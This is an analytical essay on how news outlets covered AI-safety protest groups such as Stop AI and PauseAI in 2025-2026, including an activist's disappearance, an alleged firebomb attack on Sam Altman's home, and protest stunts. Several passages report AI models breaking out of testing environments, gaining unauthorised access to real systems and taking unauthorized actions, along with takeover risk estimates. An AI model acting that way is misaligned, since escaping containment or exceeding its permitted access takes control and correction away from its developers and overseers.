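But a company's motive for making a claim doesn't make the claim false. The protesters don't share that motive, since they have nothing to sell and are asking the companies to stop making the product. The companies' behaviour has also changed since 2023. If fear were simply good for sales, OpenAI would have little reason to back a super PAC that attacks "doomers". OpenAI could still want to impress investors while keeping legislators calm, so its support for the super PAC weakens Merchant's argument without refuting it.

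The scholars' other claim, that AGI was probably decades away, looks much weaker since Anthropic warned investors about recursive self-improvement in November 2026. Companies put warnings in a prospectus partly because investors can sue over risks it leaves out, though a sceptic could call this one a sales pitch too, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

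## How did threats and violence change the coverage?

In early 2025, police arrested Stop AI members for trespassing at OpenAI's offices. That November, reporters began writing about a co-founder of the group who might want to kill people at the offices. In April 2026, police arrested a man over a firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home. Some of the coverage that followed treated the protesters as a possible source of danger.

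### A co-founder disappears

Stop AI had invited reporters to a San Francisco courthouse at 8 a.m. on 21 November 2025. The activists Sam Kirchner, Guido Reichstadter and Wynd Kaufmyn were to speak about their coming trial for blocking OpenAI's doors, according to a press release that Nirit Weiss-Blatt found for her Techdirt article. Kirchner had told a podcast a year earlier, "What I want to do is get on the news." He went missing that morning, and Wired reported the same day that OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices.

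Wired did not name the activist. According to its report, as quoted by Weiss-Blatt, an internal OpenAI alert warned that he had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" and might have tried to get weapons. The company told staff to take off their badges when leaving and to avoid clothes with its logo. But a member of its security team also wrote that there was "no indication of active threat activity".

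Stop AI named Kirchner the next day. In its statement, the group described the alleged assault over its funds and said his remarks renouncing nonviolence had made the victim fear he might get a weapon. The group had not believed that he had one or posed an immediate threat, and it knew of no specific threat, but it worried that he might be a danger "to himself or others".

The allegations soon became more definite. In early December, The San Francisco Standard reported that callers had told police Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". According to Weiss-Blatt's summary of that report, police warned that he could be armed and dangerous. The headline of Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run* dropped the "could be", and the article described him as hiding from police. In April 2026, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, a Fortune newsletter,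 that a man had threatened to attack OpenAI's staff, without using "allegedly" or citing a source.

"On the run" also suggests that Kirchner was fleeing arrest over the threats, but the warrant Weiss-Blatt describes was for missing a court hearing in the case about OpenAI's doors. Kirchner had left his laptop and phone behind and his home unlocked, and friends told The Atlantic they suspected he was camping somewhere. SFGATE's headline about a "grueling search" for a "tech activist" fits those facts at least as well as Futurism's.

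City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, went furthest. It described Kirchner as "an actual would-be assassin, perhaps armed", although it acknowledged that nobody knew whether he was the man in an emergency call about threats near an OpenAI office. It also misreported Stop AI's statement, writing that the group had accused him of assaulting a member who would not let him buy a weapon with the group's money. The group had said only that the victim feared he might get a weapon.

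Much of the public case against Kirchner comes from people in Stop AI. Matthew Hall, the leader he allegedly punched, showed The Atlantic an emergency room discharge form, which supports the claim that he was injured but can't show who injured him. The magazine attributed the emergency calls to Kirchner's fellow activists, which is hard to reconcile with the group's statement that it knew of no specific threat. The Atlantic could not reach Kirchner for comment. Stop AI had some reason to distance itself from him, but it went to the police despite having a strong reason to keep the matter quiet. I therefore give its account a fair amount of weight, without treating the threats as proven.

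The Atlantic's December profile described the suspect in more personal detail. Friends said he often talked about AI killing his sister and seemed to be suffering under the strain of his beliefs. Hall recalled that, the morning after the alleged assault, he said "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". This human-interest framing made him easier to understand than the police warning did, but the profile still treated his reasons for fearing AI mostly as facts about his state of mind.

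KQED's report on a Stop AI arrest had included Kirchner's argument, quoting an interview from a February 2025 protest in which he said that nobody can prove a system smarter than people "will stay safe forever". City Journal wrote much more about why Kirchner might be dangerous than about why he thought AI was dangerous. It called Stop AI's arguments "too involved to revisit here" and gave them one sentence in brackets.

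He was still missing in April 2026, according to Goldman.

### The attack on Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set an exterior gate on fire. Less than an hour later, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Police arrested him there. Nobody was hurt.

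Prosecutors say the suspect came to San Francisco to kill Altman. Officers allegedly found kerosene, a lighter and a document called "Your Last Warning". Local News Matters reports that the document advocated killing the heads of AI companies and listed names and addresses. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, lists the federal charges as attempted destruction of property by explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. The state charges include attempted murder.

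His lawyer, the public defender Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). He pleaded not guilty in state court in May, Rodriguez reported. On 8 July, his lawyer said he had acute psychosis at the time, and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). By then, no court had ruled on whether he did it or why.

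Reporters connected Moreno-Gama to the protesters through PauseAI's public server on Discord, an online chat platform, which he had joined about two years before the attack. PauseAI counted 34 messages from him and said that none "contained explicit calls to violence". Goldman quotes one from 3 December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

Anyone who knows what happened four months later will read that sentence as a warning, but on a server where people also plan marches and letters to politicians, it could easily have passed for encouragement to join in. The word "explicit" in PauseAI's defence leaves open the possibility that some messages hinted at violence. Still, 34 messages in two years do not suggest that he was central to the group. Holly Elmore told Goldman that he had taken no further steps to join and had no official role, and that the server was separate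 from the channels PauseAI US uses to organise.

According to Stop AI, he had joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting several months before the attack. A critic could see the question as a missed warning, but the exchange is also evidence that the group turned away talk of violence.

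Fortune covered the attack in three ways in four days. On 13 April, Fortune (2026) profiled the suspect under a headline that called him an "AI doomer", a term that news headlines about the peaceful groups had mostly avoided. Two days later, Goldman published a guide to PauseAI and Stop AI, "the anti-AI groups facing questions after the attack". On 16 April, Nolan's newsletter discussed the general public's dislike of AI.

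Goldman's guide is fairer than its headline. The first paragraph reports that both groups condemned the attack and that the suspect was never a member of either. The guide then explains how the groups differ and includes the views of a critic, an extremism researcher and both organisations. But the headline presents the groups as partly to blame, and the article's history of Stop AI leads to Kirchner. Nobody in the article alleges that Kirchner and Moreno-Gama knew each other. A reader could still see a pattern, although the article describes only two men who shared a fear and had used the same organisations very differently.

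The guide also shows how the attack affected coverage of a peaceful protest. Elmore was on her way to Washington for a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress when she started getting questions about the attack on Altman's house. The demonstration appeared in Fortune in a photograph and as part of her reply.

Nolan cites a March NBC News poll in which 26% of voters held positive views of AI and 46% held negative ones, and lists jobs, data centres and chatbots' harm to mental health among the causes. This is useful context for the protests, but it explains the attack poorly, because Moreno-Gama's alleged writings were about "our impending extinction" and polls don't measure who becomes violent. Nolan also reports that someone fired a gun near Altman's property that Sunday and that it was unclear whether Altman was the target, but later refers to "the attacks on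 Altman".

Other outlets followed the authorities more closely. Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) includes a photograph of the heads of the local FBI office, the police and the district attorney's office at a news conference. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* opens with the federal authorities' description of the attack as domestic terrorism. In June, Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) relayed a San Francisco Chronicle report that police were looking for a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. That request alone is weak evidence that she was a co-conspirator, though police may have known more.

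### Member, follower or believer?

Reports that "link" a suspect to a protest group can mean that he belonged to it, that it influenced him, or that he shared its members' beliefs. Each claim needs different evidence.

| Claim | Kirchner | Moreno-Gama |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Co-founder of Stop AI, which expelled him after the alleged assault | Both groups say he was never a member; he posted on their public forums |
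| Influence towards violence | Unclear, since he helped to shape the group's message himself | Unproven |
| Shared belief | Yes | Yes, on extinction, according to court documents |

Membership is the easiest to check, though even that can be unclear. Stop AI says it removed Reichstadter as well as Kirchner in 2025, but Gazetteer SF's 2026 report *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* describes Reichstadter as currently affiliated with the group, and he spoke at its press conference.

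Shared belief is easy to establish, but it is the weakest evidence connecting someone with the attack. Many AI researchers also fear extinction. If sharing that fear were enough, it would even connect Altman, the victim, whom Kaufmyn has quoted as saying that the worst case is "lights out for all of us".

Outside influence on the suspect matters most and is the hardest to show. Fox 11 reported the alleged motive as "radicalized views" on the risks of AI. The court documents support the part about his views. "Radicalized" also implies that something or someone changed him, and critics and protesters are arguing about that claim.

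### Does talk of extinction radicalise people?

In December 2024, Weiss-Blatt asked on Twitter whether Stop AI was "creating the next Unabomber" and attached a screenshot from Kirchner about getting arrested. Eleven months later, OpenAI locked its doors because of him. She deserves credit for the warning, although one good warning doesn't show how often such warnings are right.

Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that apocalyptic talk alone can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose", and that the people "fueling AI panic" bear some responsibility. City Journal lists the warning signs as a disaffected young person who is consumed by abstract risks, sure of being right, and part of a community that "keeps ratcheting up the moral stakes". It says the missing element was a circle of supporters willing to look the other way.

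City Journal acknowledges that Stop AI's members reported their own co-founder to the police, which weakens its argument. Its comparison of the conditions to those among extreme climate activists is also weak. Its examples are people who decide not to have children or who admire others for setting themselves on fire. Giving something up or idolising self-harm is very different from attacking a company's staff.

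Critics also disagree about the Zizians, a group associated with several killings and led by someone preoccupied with AI. Weiss-Blatt calls them a "murder cult" of doomers. City Journal attributes the killings to petty grievances or psychosis, with no immediate connection to AI activism.

The argument is stronger if it distinguishes predictions from accusations. Someone who predicts that "AI may kill everyone" can respond by lobbying for a treaty. Reichstadter accused identifiable people with a known office address when he wrote about OpenAI, "These people want to see you dead". Stop AI described its protests as an attempt to slow OpenAI's "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on earth". City Journal describes a protest where someone dressed as a robot with an OpenAI logo pretended to shoot a handcuffed man in the head. Most people think that force can be justified to stop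 a murder, so a group that calls its opponents murderers while preaching nonviolence is asking its followers to reject the obvious conclusion that force against those opponents can be justified.

Much less of this evidence concerns PauseAI. Weiss-Blatt's example is a 2024 documentary in which Elmore holds a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI" and urges activists to grasp how little time is left. Weiss-Blatt acknowledges that Elmore never advocates violence. A ban on warnings like Elmore's would also silence the scientists and company heads who have given similar ones.

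People in Stop AI conceded part of the point. Hall told The Atlantic that the group would move away from "just trying to scare people, even if the truth is scary". Another activist who knew Kirchner had sometimes talked to him about toning it down.

Elmore's reply was mostly about responsibility. She said PauseAI's position on violence "has always been incredibly clear", that the group had "no reason to think that this person had much to do with us", and that the coverage had smeared it. This answers the claim about membership well but doesn't really address Weiss-Blatt's argument that a message can affect someone its authors have never met.

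Mauro Lubrano, the extremism researcher, told Goldman it would be wrong to blame violence on the existence of groups that want regulation or a pause, which he separates from groups that want to destroy technology by force. He said the Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns, and that dismissing today's critics could breed resentment and push a few people on the margins to extremes. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued for carrying on because nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

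Weiss-Blatt wants the protesters to change how they talk, while Lubrano wants everyone else to engage with them. The two cases don't settle who is right. Kirchner had complained that the movement was going too slowly and that nonviolence wasn't working, which fits Lubrano's account, but he was also living with the terror that Weiss-Blatt describes. Stop AI told Moreno-Gama not to talk about violence, and its rule kept such talk off its forum, but he allegedly went on to attack Altman.

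His lawyers' claim of psychosis doesn't refute Weiss-Blatt either, because she is worried about vulnerable people. But it makes the cause harder to identify, since a person in psychosis may adopt whatever frightening idea is common at the time, and warnings about AI were widespread in 2026. To show that the protesters' language makes violence more likely, a researcher would have to compare people who had heard it with similar people who had not, and the cases of two suspects can't provide that comparison.

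### Did the danger frame last?

Kirchner's disappearance brought Stop AI national attention, but the group's other activities received little of it. When Kaufmyn was about to go on trial in 2026, about 20 supporters held a press conference on the steps of City Hall. Gazetteer SF was the only outlet that came in response to the press release. When its reporter asked about Kirchner, Kaufmyn turned to the livestream camera and begged him to get in touch.

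The report still gave most of its space to the trial, and two paragraphs to Kirchner. It explained that Kaufmyn hoped to use a necessity defence, which excuses breaking a law to prevent a more serious harm, and that she could face up to a year in jail. The speeches had not softened much. David Krueger, an AI researcher, urged the crowd to take non-violent action and said that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads".

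Two reports from the same week of the following July portrayed the movement very differently. On 11 July, Hunter photographed hundreds of people walking across a San Francisco drawbridge with banners. Two days later, the Israeli news site ynet ran *מוביל בתנועת ההתנגדות ל-AI נעלם והפעילים מתכוננים למלחמה* (קאהאן, 2026), whose headline means that a leader of the resistance to AI has vanished and the activists are preparing for war. The leader, Kirchner, had by then been missing for almost eight months. According to the report's summary, the groups worry American security agencies, and the disappearance has raised fears of a violent campaign against technology companies and their computing infrastructure.

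Hunter's introduction to the photographs mentions neither Kirchner nor the attack on Altman's home, but it is only a few sentences long, so the omission means very little. A count of reports on peaceful protests since April 2026 would show whether journalists now routinely mention the violence as background. The count would need to separate Stop AI's protests from those of groups with no connection to Kirchner or the attacker.

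## When are protesters shown as having been right?

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). When PauseAI UK protested at Downing Street the following week, reporters could present its members as ordinary people repeating what insiders admitted, and perhaps as having noticed the danger first.

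### Borrowed authority

PauseAI UK had been warning the government for three years before Hubinger gave his estimate, but IBTimes UK's headline, "AI Protesters Take Scientists' Warning to Downing Street", presents the protesters as delivering his warning. Foot gets the order right, writing that the campaign's warnings had "finally got mainstream media attention". The group's director, Joseph Miller, told Foot that after Coxon spoke, "Suddenly the message clicks." PauseAI's message had hardly changed, but someone from Anthropic was now delivering it.

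Foot also overstated the warning by writing of a 10% chance of extinction "by the end of the decade". Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years, to about 2036. The earlier date came from Coxon, who wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by then but gave no probability. Hubinger also thought the risk from current models was "low", a qualification that appears in The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP.

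Reporters also cited insiders' warnings during the 2025 hunger strikes. The Verge quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in 2023 estimated the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Particle News, a site that summarises other outlets' reporting, connected the fasts to "rising warnings about AI risks" and named Geoffrey Hinton. Quoting a company head is effective because executives would normally play down their product's dangers, although some critics think alarm helps to sell it. Such quotations are good evidence that informed people share the fear, but weaker evidence that it is correct.

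A protester's own career can also lend their warnings credibility. Futurism, citing the news site Firstpost, reported that the San Francisco march of March 2026 included former tech workers and researchers, but did not say how many. "Tech worker" also covers people such as designers of shopping websites, who know little more than other marchers about how to control a superintelligence.

Reporters can describe the same crowd in different ways. In headlines about PauseAI's London march of 21 November 2026, Anadolu called the marchers activists and CiudadCCS called them young people. A reporter who called them tech workers would give readers more reason to trust their judgement, but would need to find out how many had worked on AI.

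Huck instead stresses how ordinary the protesters are. Its feature describes "a growing number of ordinary people" who refuse to accept that the future is settled, and says that Laiba Rehman, the student who helped to organise an emergency protest after Coxon quit, "is no technophobe". But the caption to her quotation calls her an "AI safety writer". The favourable portrayal works best when a protester has some credential and is enough like the reader to be sympathetic.

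### Whistle-blowers, experts and protesters

A whistle-blower reveals facts from inside an organisation that outsiders could not otherwise learn. An expert who gives a warning interprets evidence, much of which may already be public. A protester publicises a warning and demands action. One person can do all three, but a reporter should check each role differently, by asking a whistle-blower for proof, an expert for reasons, and a protester for the source of the claim.

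Coxon comes closest to being a whistle-blower, but he only partly fits. He disclosed what his colleagues thought, saying that they could see the hazards and carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Hubinger's reply supported this account. But the reports on Coxon's resignation mention no leaked document, hidden test result or secret incident. The summer's most alarming facts came from the companies themselves. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, recounts how OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

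The coverage credits none of the best-known protesters with revealing a company's secrets. Guido Reichstadter used to own a jewellery business, and Rehman was studying astrophysics. Miller and Michaël Trazzi have some claim to expertise, since both have worked as AI researchers. At the March rally, Trazzi cited public statements, telling reporters, "it's the lab CEOs themselves that [say] the risk is real."

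Reporters treat former employees who speak out differently from people who protest. Fortune calls Coxon an "AI insider" and reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. It covers his argument, Senator Bernie Sanders's support for it, and the sceptics who suspect companies of making their products sound all-powerful. The Straits Times includes his view that no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Neither article describes his appearance or discusses whether fear has clouded his judgement. Stanciuc also clarifies that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate, not fake.

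The gap is just as clear in coverage of Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards. He told Fortune (2026) that the companies' temporary pauses were a good first step but that "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" was needed. This is close to the conditional promise that Trazzi had fasted for. Fortune quoted Adler's condition, while Business Insider's summary had left out Trazzi's. Adler knows more than most protesters about how OpenAI makes decisions, but that experience matters less to whether companies should slow down together, which anyone can argue about.

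Insiders' words get distorted too. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Stanciuc overstated this as the company being "not on a path to finding one" and called Hubinger's statement "unprompted", although Hubinger was replying to Coxon. A summary at the top of the Straits Times article, labelled as AI-generated, describes Anthropic as admitting that it lacks a clear plan, but Hubinger was giving his own view on his own account.

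### Did the events of 2026 change the tone?

By the autumn, reporters could easily find respected people who shared the protesters' fears. At the end of July, more than 1,000 tech employees, including Amodei, had asked Washington to support a coordinated slowdown. In November, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). The Future of Life Institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) on 18 November, five days before Elliot Callender began his fast over the same issue.

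The public was also worried. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

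These polls make it hard to portray worry about AI as fringe. They don't measure support for the protesters, since someone who worries about jobs can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a treaty. A majority's concern also isn't evidence about what a superintelligence would do, because most respondents had no special knowledge of the subject.

The tone of some reports softened. The clearest case is TechSpot, where the same writer was more sympathetic to Callender than to the strikers of 2025. Foot's report is friendlier still, though it also mentions sceptics who suspect a marketing ploy. But in July ynet was still writing about activists preparing for war. A handful of articles can't establish a trend, and reporters' feelings about AI may have changed more than their feelings about the protesters.

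Politicians credited industry insiders. Sanders wrote that "the very people building this technology" admit it could threaten humanity's future. In an article about the Downing Street protest, Foot reported that the British minister Louise Haigh told a trade union congress the same day that the government should "heed the warnings" of those "at the forefront" of developing AI.

### The delay and the man outside

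On 30 November 2026, the eighth day of Callender's hunger strike outside Anthropic, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model. The timing gave reporters an obvious opportunity to credit protesters with influence, if they were inclined to.

The delay moved pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that the two main reasons were to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve its alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

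ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), another Associated Press report, mentions "watchdogs" who had for years urged the industry to slow down, and links to the open letter of March 2023. It adds that pressure had grown because AI models had appeared to evade instructions. Lotz's Axios report, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), describes a "snowball of warnings" from executives, researchers and society at large. Neither article mentions a protest or Callender. Many other outlets covered the delay, and Semblen's coverage-tracking page, *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*, counts 31 in total.

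Leaving Callender out was reasonable. Anthropic had planned to start the work in November, and he began fasting only on the 23rd. Amodei called the decision recent but gave no date, so the fast could have begun too late to affect it, and nothing in his stated reasons suggests that the fast influenced him. The delay also met none of Callender's eight conditions, and he was still outside two days later.

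Amodei had not adopted the protesters' view, either. In the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A headline containing "paused", like StanislavKrym's, could easily give the opposite impression. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought the essay did not go far enough. Lifland's group of forecasters, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal, a position close to PauseAI's.

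The earlier pauses have explanations that don't involve protesters. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training after three incidents with its agents, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

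AI companies have at times become less cautious as well as more cautious. In February Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks, arguing that less careful rivals would otherwise dominate. In the autumn METR, an independent monitoring group, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. To show that protests had slowed a company, a reporter would need evidence such as an internal document or a decision-maker's testimony, not just a pause that followed a protest.

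### How much did they get right?

"They were right" can refer to several claims, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

| Protesters' claim | Evidence by December 2026 | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Companies are racing although their staff see the danger | Coxon described this at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Hubinger backed him | Whether a joint slowdown would hold |
| AI systems may escape their developers' control | Models broke out of testing environments | Whether an escape could become impossible to reverse |
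| AI could cause human extinction | Serious experts think so, and others disagree | How likely it is |

A report can fairly treat the first two claims as early warnings. In March, Futurism described Reichstadter's fear of a system that could "break containment", and within months two companies reported limited versions of that. The "unknown horrors" he expected to follow had not happened.

Predictions of extinction are different because nobody can confirm them beforehand and no journalists would be left to report that they had come true. If the true risk over ten years were 10%, humanity would still survive nine times out of ten, so surviving to 2036 would be only slight evidence against Hubinger's estimate. Rehman made a riskier prediction when she told Huck in October 2026 that extinction could come within two years. If she meant that it probably would, surviving past the end of 2028 would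 be stronger evidence against her claim.

Miller's forecast is the hardest to check. He told Foot that 10% was "somewhat optimistic" if AI development wasn't paused, but that he didn't expect extinction because people would realise the danger and stop. If companies do stop and nothing terrible happens, he can say the warnings worked, and a sceptic can say there was never much to fear.

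## How do activists design protests for the press?

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his few posts on X drew press coverage around the world. Protesters who have never worked at an AI company have to give reporters another reason to cover them. One way is to stage a stunt, an action that may be sincere but is meant mainly to get into photographs, videos and news reports.

### What a reporter needs

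Much of PauseAI's guide to organising a protest is about the press. "Journalists like protests," PauseAI tells organisers, and even one person standing alone can have a big impact with some media attention. It advises them to pick a place that matches the message, such as a company's headquarters or a ministry, and if possible a day when something relevant is happening there. It also tells them to have a clear request, send journalists a press release 24 to 48 hours ahead, and prepare some quotes. It recommends signs with thick letters, few words and no swearing, which the media often won't publish.

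The guide advises protesters to bunch together in front of a government building or company logo, and the photographer to crop the picture to "make it feel more crowded". Newsrooms often use activists' own pictures, and an outlet that sends nobody has only the organisers' cropped version to go on. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*, a report on a 2026 protest at OpenAI, has a photograph by Michaël Trazzi at the top. Platformer's reporter was also there and described "a small throng", so readers could check the picture against that description.

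A protest also needs a reason to be in the news that day. PauseAI's *Communication strategy* tells members to respond quickly to news and frame it to advance the cause. The risk is that coverage will focus on the news item instead of the cause. PauseAI's February 2024 protest at OpenAI made the news, but one headline in the group's list of its press coverage puts "military collaboration" ahead of "AGI concerns", even though the group mainly fears losing control of AI.

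Stop AI took much the same approach in July 2025. The day before a protest at OpenAI, it sent out a press release headlined "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" with the address, the hours and three people to call (Stop AI, 2025). The release demanded a permanent ban on AGI. It also gave reporters a striking statistic, that 2,778 AI researchers had put the chance of AGI causing extinction at 19%. This overstates the survey's result, because the question covered extinction or permanent disempowerment, and 19% was the mean answer to one version of it. The median answer to that version was 10%.

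Nirit Weiss-Blatt's list in Techdirt has no coverage of that protest. The table compares it with three protests that did get some.

| | Stop AI, February 2025 | PauseAI, June 2025 | Stop AI, July 2025 | Climate and anti-Big Tech groups, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address | OpenAI headquarters | Google DeepMind, London | OpenAI headquarters | OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle |
| Image | Chained doors | Mock trial | None in the release | "AI agents" in pink vests |
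| Reason to report it then | Members had said they would risk arrest | Google's late safety report | None in the release | Two OpenAI models had escaped a test |
| Examples of coverage | Local television, student newspaper | Local newspaper | None listed | Local technology site, New York Post |

The July protest took place at a famous address and had people ready to talk, but nothing distinguished it from the group's other visits there. KALW (2025), a San Francisco radio station, describes Stop AI as holding "a monthly protest", and a monthly event is hard to pitch as news. Four protests are too few to prove that the missing image and news hook were the cause, but they are consistent with that explanation.

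### Arrests with advance notice

Before Stop AI's October 2024 sit-in, an organiser wrote in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, "We will be arrested on the 21st." The members planned to block the gate again each time they were released, until a court kept them in custody, and then to use the necessity defence at trial.

Each step would give reporters a new event to cover, and the last would put the danger of AI before a jury. Sam Kirchner said on a podcast that he wanted to "get on the news" and that he hoped to find a prosecutor willing to charge OpenAI's executives with attempted murder, according to Techdirt.

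Stop AI's online invitation to its blockade of OpenAI's headquarters on 22 February 2025 promised "a legal protest". The group also announced that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting in front of the doors, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. The invitation's slogan, "Justice For Suchir!", referred to Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had accused the company of misusing copyrighted data. The invitation stated that he had been "killed", although San Francisco's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide.

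The offices were closed that Saturday, so the chain on the doors can't have kept many people from working, but it made a strong picture. Kirchner explained it through a bullhorn, saying that the company "should not exist" if it was trying to build something it admitted could kill everyone. FOX 11 Los Angeles opened with the fear of extinction and reported the demands to shut the company and ban AGI, so in this case the public learned of the demands along with the stunt.

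That December, Guido Reichstadter announced on X that he would protest at OpenAI again, although a judge had barred him from the premises. Police arrested him the day before his trial was due to start. KQED reported the arrest in *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, but much of the article is about why the defendants fear AI. They admitted blocking the doors and told KQED that they were going to court to raise awareness, not to prove their innocence. Reichstadter thought the blockades had worked, because they had "gotten attention around the world".

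The trial itself got them much less attention. Gazetteer SF reported that Wynd Kaufmyn blamed short notice for the poor turnout at her press conference before the trial, since it was only the previous Thursday that the court had ordered her to appear. The AI researcher Stuart Russell testified in her defence, but the jury found her guilty on all four counts. "It really made me disappointed in humans," she said of the verdict in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The judge dismissed one count and sentenced her to two weeks in jail.

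### Who served Sam Altman?

On 3 November 2025, Altman had just sat down on a San Francisco stage with the basketball coach Steve Kerr when a man climbed up and said he had a subpoena, an order to appear as a witness. The audience booed, and security staff led him away.

The man was an investigator for the Public Defender's Office, according to the office's statement to Simon and Council (2025) in *Sam Altman apparently subpoenaed moments into SF talk with Steve Kerr*. He was therefore working for the defendants' lawyers but was not a lawyer in the case himself. KQED called him a member of the defence team. Stop AI called him "our public defender", meaning the lawyer the city provides for defendants who can't afford one, and Techdirt repeated this. A photo caption in The Daily Beast's *Billionaire AI Overlord Ambushed Onstage* also called him "a San Francisco Public Defender".

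The event's host, Manny Yekutiel, suspected a stunt. The office said its investigators had already tried several times to serve Altman at OpenAI's headquarters and through its online portal. That is an ordinary reason to look for him at a public event. None of these accounts shows that Stop AI chose the theatre.

The group did know how to use the moment, and its fast statement helped shape the coverage. Simon and Council updated their report twice. The first version, at 9:30 that night, described a man, a piece of paper and a booing crowd, but didn't mention the dangers of AI. Stop AI posted its explanation on X overnight, and by 8:30 the next morning the report included the blockades, the coming trial and the "extinction threat" that the group wanted a jury to consider.

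Activists also helped spread the pictures. The Daily Beast took its photograph from the X account of Remmelt Ellen, a Stop AI organiser. *Legal Trouble*, Landymore's report for Futurism, used an image from the account @tombibbys, which appears to belong to Tom Bibby, who handles PauseAI's communications.

Outlets differed in how much of the protesters' argument they reported. KTVU's *Warriors coach Steve Kerr, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discuss leadership, innovation* treats the evening as a civic occasion and first mentions the interruption in the fourth paragraph. The Daily Beast used "ambushed" in its headline but interviewed Kirchner, who argued that people could not turn off a system more intelligent than they are. Neither The Daily Beast nor Simon and Council mention that Stop AI wants a permanent global ban. KALW mentioned it later that month, quoting the group's interim leader in its coverage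 of the defendants' court date.

Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event* reported that Altman would need to appear at the trial. A court cancelled the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF, but serving it onstage remains one of the group's best-known publicity moments.

### A mock trial outside DeepMind

PauseAI's protest code requires people to obey the law, so the group can't use arrests to make news. Instead, it held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind in London on 30 June 2025, straight after a weekend conference for its members. According to PauseAI UK's *PauseCon London 2025*, having so many members in one place was a chance to hold the group's biggest protest and attract the media and politicians.

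PauseAI made an unusually specific accusation, that Google had broken its 2024 promise to test its models rigorously and be open about the process. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, without a safety report, and published a thin one a month later. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* summarizes the message as "Stick to your commitments" and lists three demands: that Google define when a model counts as deployed, give a timetable for future safety reports, and name the outside bodies that test each model.

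Loubser's report for the Islington Tribune, *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, includes none of the three. It does include the broken promises and a reply from Google, but it opens with the warning that AI could wipe everybody out.

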